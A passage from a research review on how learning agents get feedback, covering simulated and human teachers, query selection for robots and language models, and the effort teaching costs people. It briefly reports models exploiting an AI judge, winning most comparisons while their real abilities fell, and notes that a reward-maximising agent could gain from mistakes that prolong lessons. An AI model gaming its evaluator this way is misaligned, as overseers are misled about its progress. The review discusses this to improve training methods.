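Researchers often use a simulated teacher, a program that stands in for the person, to test how well a method works on a particular task. Learning theory can bound the number of labels the method needs, but it doesn't show how well the method performs on that task. The program can answer thousands of questions in seconds and follows the same rule in every run, so researchers can change whether the teacher or the agent initiates feedback, or which questions the agent asks, while keeping everything else the same.

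### Who should decide when the teacher helps

Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, compared three arrangements in the game Pac-Man: the teacher decides when to help, the student asks, or they share the decision. In the main experiments, the student was a reinforcement learning agent that had practised alone for 100 games. The teacher was another agent trained in the same way until it stopped improving. The teacher could give only a limited amount of advice, each time naming a move. The student made that move and learned from the result as usual.

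Advice such as "go left" shows the student what to do, as a takeover does, so the experiment is evidence about initiative but not specifically about preference queries.

Several of the rules depend on the *importance* of a state, which *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is, as before, the expected total reward after action $a$ in state $s$. If Pac-Man can expect 900 points by going left and 300 by going right towards a ghost, the importance is 600. In an empty corridor where the moves are worth 850 and 840, it is 10, and a wrong turn hardly matters.

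| Rule | Who decides | When the teacher gives advice |
|---|---|---|
| Early Advising | Teacher | In every state until the budget runs out |
| Early Correcting | Teacher | Whenever the student is about to make a different move from the teacher's |
| Advise Important | Teacher | When $I(s) > 200$ by the teacher's estimates |
| Correct Important | Teacher | When $I(s) > 200$ and the student is about to make a different move |
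| Ask Important | Student | When $I(s) > 50$ by the student's estimates |
| Ask Uncertain | Student | When $I(s) < 30$ by the student's estimates |
| Ask Unfamiliar | Student | When the state is unusually far from any the student has visited |

Ask Important and Ask Uncertain use the same quantity in opposite ways. A small gap, like a predicted preference close to 50%, can reflect either ignorance or a choice that doesn't matter.

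Correct Important worked best. After 200 training games with the teacher, students advised under this rule averaged 3,055.64 points, compared with 2,688.03 for the next best rule. The other rules that Amir and colleagues compared with it all beat having no advice, but did not differ significantly from one another.

However, the teacher had to assess 72,382 states to use up its advice under Correct Important. Under Ask Unfamiliar, the most demanding of the student's rules, it assessed only 6,359. If a person needed one second per state, they would have to watch for about 20 hours under Correct Important and 1 hour and 46 minutes under Ask Unfamiliar.

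The shared arrangements are meant to combine the benefits of both. The student uses one of its rules to ask for attention, and the teacher then uses Correct Important to decide whether to advise. After giving advice, the teacher keeps watching until the student no longer needs help.

When the student used Ask Important, this worked about as well as Correct Important alone (18.5 points better on average) and required attention in 64,711 states, 11% fewer. The saving was small even though the student asked in only about half of the states, because the advice took longer to run out. Teaching lasted 140 games instead of 90. (The paper also gives the second figure as 50, but 90 fits the difference it reports elsewhere.)

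Whether that is an improvement depends on the setting. Amir and colleagues point out that someone in a self-driving car is there for the whole journey anyway, so the number of moments that need attention matters most. For an expert who comes to a lab to train a robot, the length of the session matters more.

Another student asked at random half the time. It learned less than the student using Ask Important, and its teacher had to watch more states over a longer period. So the Ask Important student's estimates were good enough to make its requests useful. But asking when uncertain or in unfamiliar states worked significantly worse than asking at random, because students following those rules rarely asked in states where a mistake would have serious consequences.

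The shared arrangement saved much more attention with a more experienced student. When the student had practiced alone for 300 games instead of 100, the arrangement required attention in 92,163 fewer states than Correct Important, and teaching lasted only 10 games longer. A better student estimates more accurately which states are important, although it also has less to gain from advice.

Advice was especially valuable when students' earlier practice had not covered part of the game. One group first practised in a version without power pellets, which let Pac-Man eat ghosts for extra points. When the pellets were added, students with a teacher improved quickly, while those without one never learned to use them. Ask Unfamiliar also did relatively better here, probably because states near the pellets were unfamiliar to the students.

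The teacher in these experiments had unusually good information, since it could estimate the value of every move and, under Correct Important, also knew which move the student was about to make. When Amir and colleagues withheld the student's intended move, the teacher wasted advice on moves the student would have got right, and performance dropped. Pac-Man also suits rules based on importance because one mistake can end the game. Amir and colleagues expect rules based on uncertainty and unfamiliarity to be more useful in tasks where mistakes are easy to undo, such as mapping new territory.

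### Do chosen questions beat random ones?

A direct way to test query selection is to replace it with random questions. Christiano and colleagues tested their disagreement rule this way, using a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and found evidence that the rule hurt performance on some tasks. This evidence is not very strong, because they averaged only five runs per robot task and three per Atari game.

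Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to test preference-learning methods with less reliable teachers. Their simulated teachers choose between clips according to a modified Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta R_1}}{e^{\beta R_1} + e^{\beta R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_{i,t}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the true reward at step $t$ of clip $i$, and $H$ is the number of steps in each clip. The teacher chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and always picks the clip with the higher total when $\beta$ is very large. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the end of a clip counts for more than the beginning. The benchmark has one ideal teacher and five flawed ones:

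| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | Chooses with $\beta = 1$, so it often gets close pairs wrong |
| Mistake | Picks the wrong clip 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$ |

For the Myopic teacher, the first step of a 50-step clip counts only 0.6% as much as the last.

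Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both methods often did badly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers, which can give wrong answers. On the difficult task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk, skipped questions and ties helped more than the Oracle's forced choices.

In ten runs per selection method on the same walking task, PEBBLE performed better with pairs on which the reward models disagreed, or for which the predicted preference was close to 50%, than with randomly chosen pairs. Choosing pairs that were as different as possible from one another did no better than choosing at random, and it took longer to compute.

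This is fairly good evidence that selection can help, but the comparison covers only one task. The better rules also selected more pairs that the Equal teacher declared ties, and people might find these hard to judge, like the identical-looking clips in Hejna and Sadigh's study.

An agent can also choose when to ask by monitoring its own progress. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. Their method, SPARQ, requests a correction when performance gets worse or stops improving for a set number of steps. It then waits before asking again, and stops asking when its budget runs out.

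| Rule for asking | Successful attempts | Share of query budget used | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |

SPARQ and random asking each needed half as many queries as always asking. Muraleedharan and Anamika report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking. They attribute the similar query totals to the simplicity of the task, where help is about equally useful at many moments. That seems plausible, since even always asking took only 1.33 queries per success. The experiment shows that the robot could learn with fewer corrections, but not that SPARQ chose better moments to request them.

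### Preference data for language models

Similar experiments with language models have produced conflicting results. In each query, the teacher, usually another AI model, chooses between two replies to a prompt. Many of these experiments use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model to make preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model.

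*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection. Its rule picks the prompts for which the model's replies are least predictable, then the pairs of replies with the largest difference in implied reward (a score that DPO derives from how much training has changed a reply's probability). In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the rule did about as well as random selection with one AI judge and worse with two others. It also made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long.

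Selecting pairs did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, when it was trained to give less harmful replies. With random pairs, some runs badly damaged the model's general abilities. Its average benchmark score fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, but barely changed when the pairs were selected. The benefit was much smaller for the other models in this test.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) got better results with a different rule, which favours pairs that would change the model's parameters in ways that earlier pairs did not. In each round, the system chose 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs. Its choices led to higher-scoring replies than random selection on two datasets and with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

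Lin and colleagues also tested an older rule that, like the one Oh and colleagues used, favours pairs with large differences in implied reward. It did worse than random selection on one of the models. They suggest that the rule finds useful mistakes early in training but later mostly picks pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The negative result from Oh and colleagues may therefore reflect a weakness of this kind of rule more than a weakness of selection in general. Still, Lin and colleagues note that the choice of rule tends to matter less for larger models and for very noisy data.

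The best pairs for training a language model may not be the ones that reveal most about what people want. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 models reply to each prompt and compared ways of choosing two of the replies for an AI judge to assess. They used the resulting data both to fine-tune a language model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows some of the improvements over the untrained versions:

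| Pair selected | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random replies | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two replies that both look strong | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One reply that looks strong and one that looks weak | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Replies from a large model and a small one, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

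Choosing the most uncertain comparisons produced a worse language model than choosing at random, and the reward model was no better after accounting for random variation. Pairing a strong reply with a weak one worked much better for the language model. Trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs, it outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

A choice between a strong reply and a weak one is easy to predict, so it would usually be a poor question by the mutual information rule. But it gives the language model a clear example of what to imitate and what to avoid. The last row suggests that this contrast matters more than the judge's answer, because that method labels the large model's reply as better without using the judge. However, the method worked less well with two other training methods and produced the worst reward model in the comparison.

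Pairs with large differences worked well here but not for Oh and colleagues. A likely reason is that Oh and colleagues took all their replies from the model they were training, while Melikidze and colleagues could choose from 30 models of very different quality.

Larger reductions in feedback are possible when query selection is part of a broader redesign. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, their system matched a standard method that used 200,000. They predict, by extrapolation, that the advantage would grow to a factor of 1,000 with a million choices.

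The tenfold saving is the combined effect of several changes, of which query selection is only one. The standard method collects all its choices before it trains the language model, while the new system updates the model after every 64 choices and shows the teacher replies from the latest version. The new system also adds a small positive amount to each training signal, which stops performance from collapsing later.

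### How often to give feedback

Researchers have also disagreed about how much feedback an agent should get. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Tasks*, varied the amount of feedback given to five simulated robot arms with two to seven moving joints. After each move, the teacher checked with a fixed probability whether the hand had moved away from its target. If it had, the robot undid the move and tried another. The probability ranged from 0 to 0.99, with 20 robots for each setting and arm.

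No single feedback frequency was best for every arm. For the simplest arm, more feedback generally led to better final results. For a four-joint arm of the same make, a feedback probability of 0.99 cut the failure rate by 50 percentage points early in training, but the lowest failure rate it reached was 3 points higher than without feedback. For the seven-joint arm, very frequent feedback instead delayed learning. When the fastest robots were failing 10% of the time, those with a probability of 0.99 were failing about 80 points more often than robots without feedback. They eventually caught up, but a probability of 0.5 gave the best final result.

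The harm probably occurs because a teacher who undoes mistakes makes practice too easy. The robot rarely experiences the situations that follow a bad move, and then has to deal with them alone in the test. Harnack and colleagues therefore suggest changing how often the teacher gives feedback during training. On one arm, they gave no feedback at first, then gave it with a probability of 0.5 and finally 0.99. This schedule combined fast early learning with a good final result and performed better overall than the fixed settings.

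They also propose choosing the starting frequency by measuring how much the teacher helps an untrained robot. If the robot fails 80% of the time alone and 68% of the time with the teacher, the ratio is 0.85. The best starting frequencies in their experiments gave ratios between about 0.78 and 0.95, meaning the teacher prevented about 5% to 22% of the untrained robot's failures. They derived this rule from the same five arms and have not tested whether it predicts good frequencies for other arms.

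### What a simulated teacher leaves out

Simulated teachers are usually available whenever the agent needs them. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) describes a teacher present from the start as the common setting in research on advice, and also tests one that arrives late. Even a simulated teacher that arrives late sees everything from then on. Amir and colleagues could count how many states their teacher had to assess, but they could not measure how many a person would miss after several hours of watching.

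Simulated teachers also do not tire. B-Pref's Mistake teacher has a 10% chance of answering wrongly on both its first question and its two-thousandth. If people make more mistakes as they tire, a method that asks 2,000 easy questions could do better than one that asks 1,000 hard ones, but an experiment with a fixed error rate would not show this.

Most simulated teachers answer every question. B-Pref's Skip teacher is an exception, but it skips only when the true rewards of both clips are low. A person might skip a question because the clips look the same, the question is confusing, or something interrupts them.

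Human answers can be more or less useful than simulated ones. When Christiano and colleagues compared the two, human answers were between half as useful and equally useful on every robot task but one. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, which learned better from people because they had been asked to prefer clips where it stood upright. On most Atari games, human answers were about as useful as simulated ones or slightly worse. They may have been worse because contractors worked at uneven rates, so many of their answers covered the same short stretches of training.

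Models can also learn to exploit AI judges. When Oh and colleagues used their weakest judge, some models won over 90% of comparisons with their earlier versions, while their scores on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. The same judge provided the training labels and decided the comparisons, so someone looking only at the win rate would have thought the models had improved greatly.

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that tests with real people are essential and cite evidence that comparisons between preference-learning methods can give different results with human teachers than with simulated ones. They followed their own simulations with a study of 16 people.

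The problem is greatest for volunteered feedback, because the researchers have to decide in advance when the simulated teacher will give it. The agent can learn from the teacher's silence only what they built into that rule. Harnack and colleagues' teacher skips checks at random, and they compare this to a person taking breaks. But people may take a break because the robot seems to be doing well, or because they have given up on it. Loftin and colleagues' human trainers often stayed silent after mistakes, and the algorithm could learn from that habit only because real people had it.

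## Studies of how people teach and what it costs them

Most of the studies below observed people teaching in only one way, either by volunteering feedback or by answering questions. They can show how people's habits differ from the assumptions built into algorithms and how tiring the work is, but not which way of teaching trains the better agent.

### Praise and hints

In the video game *Sophie's Kitchen*, a simulated robot named Sophie learns to bake a cake. It has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people train Sophie. The teachers could drag the mouse up or down at any moment to send a reward between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about that object, but they could not give orders. They trained Sophie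 for as long as they thought necessary, and all but one succeeded. They earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could do alone after training.

On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of their session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so Sophie's progress does not explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them.

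If praise counts as +1 and criticism as −1, and 70% of messages are praise, the average message is worth about +0.4. An agent that maximizes total reward could then gain from almost anything that prolongs the lesson, including mistakes. This is another reason to treat feedback as evidence about which actions are right, as policy shaping does.

The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people also used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. For eight people, fewer than half of the messages about objects were about the object Sophie had last used.

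Sophie's learning algorithm credited every reward to what had just happened, even when the teacher meant it as a hint about what to do next. The cup robot would make the same mistake if it had just put down a saucer and the teacher pressed "good" while pointing at the mug they wanted it to take next. It would learn that putting down the saucer was right. TAMER's correction for slow reactions would not help, because it credits a press only to earlier actions.

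Many of Sophie's teachers noticed that messages about objects "did not seem to be working" and stopped sending them. Thomaz and Breazeal later let teachers recommend actions as well as reward them, and the agent's performance improved.

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold and colleagues (2020) had 20 students help an agent learn the Mountain Car task. Ten could only judge what the agent had done, and ten could only recommend what it should do. The students who recommended actions were willing to help for longer, gave advice on more than twice as many steps, and were about twice as accurate. Of the judgments given by the other students, 66% were positive, close to the figure for Sophie's Kitchen.

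The exact ratios mean little because each group had ten people and the threshold for statistical significance was lenient. But the direction of the difference fits what Sophie's teachers did. People who can see what an agent should do next seem to prefer telling it, which they can't do with only "good" and "bad" buttons.

### How feedback fades

The largest study of volunteered feedback took place at a science museum in Amsterdam. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, had 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 use TAMER to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros. Each person pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad, for up to 15 minutes. The analysis covers 498 of them, because the researchers excluded some participants for reasons such as pressing keys at random.

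The number of steps that received feedback rose early in training and then fell sharply. The recordings contain 107,395 positive and 99,702 negative presses. That is more than 400 per person, or roughly one every two seconds, a pace few people could keep up for long. Only 52% of the presses were positive, so people do not have a fixed bias towards praise that an algorithm could subtract.

In Sophie's Kitchen, by contrast, the number of rewards per action increased over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to lose interest. By the third quarter, many people were giving about one reward for every action. Some said they had realised that their feedback was helping, even though Sophie's improvements showed only after it restarted the task. The teachers were also earning money for Sophie's final performance. The reported trend leaves out the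 last quarter, so feedback may still have dropped at the end, as it did at the museum.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) explains drops in feedback by tiredness or boredom, but people may also give less feedback because they are satisfied. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback depends on what the agent already does, so praise can fade once an action has become routine. They consider this fading a useful teaching strategy because it reduces the trainer's work.

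Trainers' satisfaction does not seem to fully explain the drop in feedback at the museum. The agents' scores rose quickly and then fell, apparently because trainers moved on to harder lessons. Running to the right earns most of the points in this game, and people taught that first. Some then tried to teach Mario to pick up mushrooms, which earn nothing, and had to make him unlearn running past them. A drop in feedback is therefore not a reliable sign that an agent has learned what its trainer wants.

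Facial expressions could in principle replace some of the key presses. Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from two seconds of video whether a person was pressing the positive or the negative key. It was right 66% of the time for people given no special instructions, and 78% for people who had been told that their expressions would help train the agent and who could see how their family's or friends' agents were doing. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

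Li and colleagues trained new agents on these predictions instead of the key presses. The less accurate predictions worked only slightly better than random feedback. Agents trained on the most accurate ones scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 for agents trained on the real presses in the same plus-or-minus form. The network also made predictions only at moments when someone had pressed a key, whereas a robot in a kitchen would first have to determine whether a smile had anything to do with its behaviour.

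In *REACT* (2024), a collection of recordings of people reacting to robots, participants in a photography task also became less facially expressive as the session went on. But their expressions became livelier over the few actions before each photo, so facial reactions may still provide a usable signal at the moments that matter most to people.

### Getting people to give more

A system can encourage people to keep teaching without asking them any questions. In *Agent's informative behavior increases human trainer's engagement* (2015), Li and colleagues had 51 people train Tetris agents online, as often as they liked over seven days. One group saw only the game. Another also saw a chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and a third saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move.

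| Extra display | Time spent training | Button presses | Lines the final agent cleared per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 927 |
| Past scores | 2.2 times as much | 1.7 times as many | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 1.3 times as much | 3.9 times as many | 645 |

The trainers who saw only the game had all stopped by step 2,800, while the most persistent trainer in the experiment continued for about 20,000 steps. Trainers who saw the display of uncertainty gave by far the most feedback but produced the worst agents, although the differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant.

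A chart of the agent's uncertainty resembles a query because it shows people where the agent lacks feedback, but they still decide whether to respond. Li and colleagues suspect that the chart distracted people from the game. The program measured uncertainty by how much the current position differed from positions that had already received feedback. Any feedback therefore lowered the chart's uncertainty bar, even if it was wrong, and people may have been trying to shrink the bar instead of improving the agent's play.

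In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had a Tetris agent choose worse moves when its trainer's feedback became less frequent. Across all trainers, this did not significantly increase feedback, and the agents ended up playing worse than those that always made the move they rated highest. Among people who managed to train a competent agent, those whose agent sometimes chose worse moves in this way gave somewhat more feedback, but the difference was not quite significant in a comparison of only 10 people with 16.

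Knox and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why extra feedback did not help. The bad moves may have frustrated people into giving worse feedback. Or the extra feedback may have helped the agent tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, when it needed to tell the best move from the second best. Researchers who choose queries also have to find ones that help the agent make that finer distinction.

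In a separate experiment with 57 students, Knox and colleagues told some that they were teaching an agent and others that they were critiquing a recording of one. Both groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents learned about equally well. This makes it a little safer to draw conclusions from studies such as Cederborg and colleagues', in which people judged recorded games. However, Knox and colleagues' agents were learning in both groups, so even the people who thought they were watching a recording could see the play improve.

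Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, report that people at the museum gave slightly more feedback when a leaderboard showed how their family's or friends' agents were doing. The difference was only just statistically significant, even with hundreds of participants.

### How hard different questions are

Answering a question also takes effort, and the amount depends on its form. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, asked 144 people to help train an imaginary learner. Half of them worked on landing a spacecraft between two flags, and the other half on captioning photos. Everyone tried four kinds of response:

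- demonstrating, by flying the spacecraft or typing a caption
- giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one landing or caption
- comparing two landings or captions and choosing the better one
- marking the best part of a landing, or the part of a photo that best justified its caption.

Koppol and colleagues call the last kind "Evaluating", but what this report calls evaluative feedback corresponds to the thumbs. The table gives the main significant differences and people's overall preferences:

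| Measure | Spacecraft | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Reported mental effort | Marking hardest; comparing harder than thumbs | Marking hardest |
| Time to answer | Marking slowest; comparing slower than thumbs or demonstrating | Marking slowest |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for demonstrating and thumbs than for comparing or marking | Highest for demonstrating, then thumbs |
| Order of preference | Demonstrating, comparing, thumbs, marking | Thumbs, comparing, demonstrating, marking |

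On the spacecraft task, comparisons were more work than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, partly because a comparison involves watching two videos instead of one. People still preferred comparing, even though it took longer and they were less confident, so the method that takes less effort is evidently not always the more pleasant one.

Koppol and colleagues also measured mental load indirectly, by having people press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. A slow reaction suggests that the main task is taking up attention. On the captions, people reacted fastest while marking photos, although they had rated that as the hardest kind of response. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on the marking questions and so had more chance to attend to the circle. Ranking the four kinds of response by reaction time alone would have given a quite different order.

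Participants answered only five questions of each kind, so these results apply to people who were not yet tired. Answering may be much harder by the three-hundredth comparison, particularly if a disability makes each answer physically tiring.

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. They then expressed their preferences about its speed, how often it should notify them and how far away it should stay. Each person used three methods, in varying order:

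| Method | Average time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with fixed options | 4 min 10 s | Completed |
| Open-ended comments, spoken or typed | 6 min 16 s | Completed |
| Pairwise comparisons | 30 min (time limit) | About 41 of 153 comparisons |

The full set would have taken nearly two hours at about 44 seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so the time a comparison takes can vary by a factor of ten depending on the material and the person.

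Participants also filled in the NASA-TLX after each method. Open-ended comments scored better than comparisons on all six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Comments were also less mentally and physically demanding than the fixed questionnaire, but average effort and frustration were slightly higher. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one participant who was still exhausted from doing the comparisons immediately beforehand. Without that participant, comments scored better than the questionnaire on effort and frustration too.

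The comparison method in this study was unusually demanding because it set out to cover every possible pair, while a system with query selection would ask about far fewer. Shankar and colleagues argue that even selected queries would be too many for these users, but they did not test this, or whether comments led to better robot behaviour than the other methods. All three methods were forms of queried feedback, so the experiment provides evidence about what form a question should take, but not about who should start the exchange.

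Answering comparisons looks much easier than physical teaching. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues had 12 participants answer comparisons that came with explanations. They set the participants' NASA-TLX scores beside those from an earlier study, also led by Merker, in which 12 other people corrected a robot by moving its arm by hand. Average physical demand was 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was also lower for the comparisons, at 17.4, and there was no sign that they took more mental effort. The scores come from separate studies, but the gap in physical demand is large and unsurprising.

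### What interruptions add

The time it takes to answer is only part of the cost of a question if the person was doing something else. If a person answers $n$ questions that take $a$ seconds each, in $k$ separate interruptions that each take $r$ seconds to recover from, the total cost in seconds is

$$T = na + kr$$

These figures for the cup robot are invented. One teacher watches the robot for an hour and presses a button 100 times, taking one second per press. Another answers 300 comparisons, taking four seconds for each, and needs 15 seconds to recover from each interruption.

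| Arrangement | Calculation | Cost in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Watching and pressing | 3,600 + 100 | 3,700 |
| Comparisons in one sitting | 300 × 4 | 1,200 |
| Comparisons in 30 batches of ten | 300 × 4 + 30 × 15 | 1,650 |
| Comparisons one at a time | 300 × 4 + 300 × 15 | 5,700 |

In one sitting, the comparisons take about a third as much of the teacher's time as watching. If the robot asks them one at a time while the teacher is washing dishes, they take about one and a half times as much, including the time to recover from each interruption. The two methods take equal time when each recovery lasts $(3{,}700 - 1{,}200)/300 \approx 8$ seconds. With batches of ten, the comparisons would still take less time than watching unless each interruption took more than 83 seconds to recover from.

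Other assumptions matter just as much. At the 44 seconds per comparison in Shankar and colleagues' study, 300 comparisons would take 3 hours and 40 minutes even without interruptions. But if the teacher has to watch anyway, like a passenger in a self-driving car, volunteered feedback adds only the 100 seconds of presses. The calculation also assumes that both sets of feedback train the robot equally well.

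Experiments support the idea that people need time to recover from an interruption, although they do not establish a figure such as 15 seconds. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes one by Bailey and colleagues, in which a computer interrupted people either in the middle of a task or at a natural break. When interrupted mid-task, people took significantly longer to finish, made more errors, and felt more discomfort and anxiety. The same question can therefore be more or less disruptive depending on when it arrives, and measuring only lost time would miss some of the disruption.

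A system that takes only its own task into account may ask for help at bad moments. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) simulates robots that take over transport jobs from hospital staff but sometimes need their help. A rule designed to minimise delays sends in robots when the queue is long, which is also when staff are busiest, so most requests for help go to people who are already occupied. In the simulation, it was possible to take staff availability into account without making the service worse.

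Saved time can be a misleading measure because it is of little use when it comes in fragments between requests. In the same simulation, every rule for dispatching robots freed some staff time, but most did not detectably reduce how often transport work displaced the staff's other duties.

One response is to limit how much of the person's attention the system can use. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tests software assistants this way, comparing them when they ask the same number of questions and when their questions place the same total burden on the person. It makes both comparisons because an assistant that asks fewer questions may still ask more burdensome ones.

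Interruptions can also reduce people's work. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants supervised a robot while classifying objects, and found it difficult to divide their attention. Without an alert, they had to notice that the robot had stopped, slowed down or returned to an area it had already explored. They said that alerts helped most when the other task was occupying them. For someone already responsible for a robot, an alert can replace some of the watching, which is the largest item in the hypothetical calculation.

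Researchers are still working out how to measure these burdens separately. In *EgoAsk* (2026), people taught a household robot about their belongings in three ways. After each round, they rated the burden of monitoring gaps, reconstructing context and being interrupted. They also completed the usual NASA-TLX scales. Answers to the three questions about reconstructing context were not consistent enough to combine into a single score, so the paper analyzes each question separately.

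## Experiments that compare the two arrangements with human teachers

A few experiments have compared the two arrangements with human teachers, with mixed results. Queries usually helped when a robot had to learn a rule about coloured shapes or when its teacher had other work to do. In a virtual workshop, though, volunteered feedback was a better guide to how safe people felt near a robot.

### Teaching Simon with and without questions

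Cakmak and colleagues had 24 people each teach the robot Simon four concepts, such as "house". The teacher placed one paper shape above another and told Simon whether the pair was an example of the concept. The 24 shapes could form 24 × 23 = 552 pairs. Each concept required particular values for three features, and the other features could vary. Teachers could also test Simon by asking it to classify a pair. They stopped when they were satisfied or thought Simon was no longer making progress.

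Simon followed a different rule about questions for each concept:

| Mode | When Simon asked a question |
|---|---|
| No questions | Never |
| Constant questions | After every label from the teacher |
| Simon's discretion | After a label that taught it nothing, or once it could already classify more than 80% of the possible pairs |
| On request | Only when the teacher asked whether it had any questions |

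To choose a question, Simon kept a list of all the rules that fitted the labels so far and looked for the pair that came closest to splitting the list in half, much as in binary search.

When Simon asked no questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly, meaning that only the correct rule was left on the list. In the three modes with questions, Simon was significantly more accurate and needed fewer labels to find the exact rule. These modes did not differ significantly from one another. Questions probably helped because teachers find it hard to keep track of which cases they have covered, even with a few hundred possible pairs.

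Simon learned faster per label when it asked questions, but the sessions were not significantly shorter. People overestimated how much Simon had learned after the session without questions, so some probably stopped too early. After sessions with questions, they underestimated it and tended to carry on after Simon had already found the rule.

The comparison with the no-question mode has a serious weakness because that mode always came first. Everyone had already taught one concept before Simon asked a question, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Each mode also had its own concept, and many people judged how easy a mode was by how intuitive they found its concept. Cakmak and colleagues varied the order of the three modes with questions, so practice matters less when comparing those, but differences between the concepts could still affect the results. Also, Simon only classified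 shapes that the teacher had laid out and did not act on its own, so teachers never had to catch a mistake as it happened.

People generally liked being asked questions, but most wanted to control when Simon asked them. Two thirds preferred questions on request to questions at Simon's discretion. The other third said that leaving the timing to Simon took less effort or felt more balanced. The survey identified the two sessions by their concepts, "alien" and "ice cream", so a few people may have picked the concept they liked rather than the mode. Opinions were split on constant questions. One person found this mode easy because it required no thought, while others felt bombarded or thought they had only a minor role.

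### Whether people answer

Most work on query selection assumes that the person will answer. Cakmak and colleagues told teachers they could ignore Simon's requests, then measured *compliance*, the share of questions teachers answered on their next turn. They expected people to answer more readily when Simon asked less often, but people answered a larger share of questions when Simon asked constantly than in the other two modes.

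The way Simon asked is part of the explanation. To keep its requests simple, Simon could ask the teacher to replace only one shape at a time, either the top or the bottom. If the pair it needed differed in both, it had to make two requests, and the first might give it no new information. This happened more often in the modes where Simon asked less, because few useful pairs remained by the time it started asking. When Simon chose when to ask, most of the questions that people declined were ones it could already answer. Some people discovered this by testing Simon on the pair instead of labelling it.

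Cakmak and colleagues also suspect that people who had led the lesson from the start had a plan and wanted to stick to it. A question can help the learner but still seem out of place to the teacher. The researchers recommend avoiding useless questions, which make people doubt that answering is worthwhile, and deciding early who leads the lesson.

Counting only answers on the next turn probably understates compliance, since a teacher might finish something else first and answer later. Still, this count is one of the few measurements of how often people ignore a learner's questions when they are free to do so. The most informative query may be less useful than a slightly less informative one that people are more willing to answer.

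### Two good examples, then questions

Simon's teachers had no instructions on how to choose examples. Cakmak and Thomaz tested the effect of giving people such instructions, using a virtual agent and the same kind of rule. In their first experiment, ten people taught however they liked, and another ten followed a plain-language version of the optimal strategy for such rules. That strategy is to give two positive examples that differ in every irrelevant feature, then one negative example for each relevant feature.

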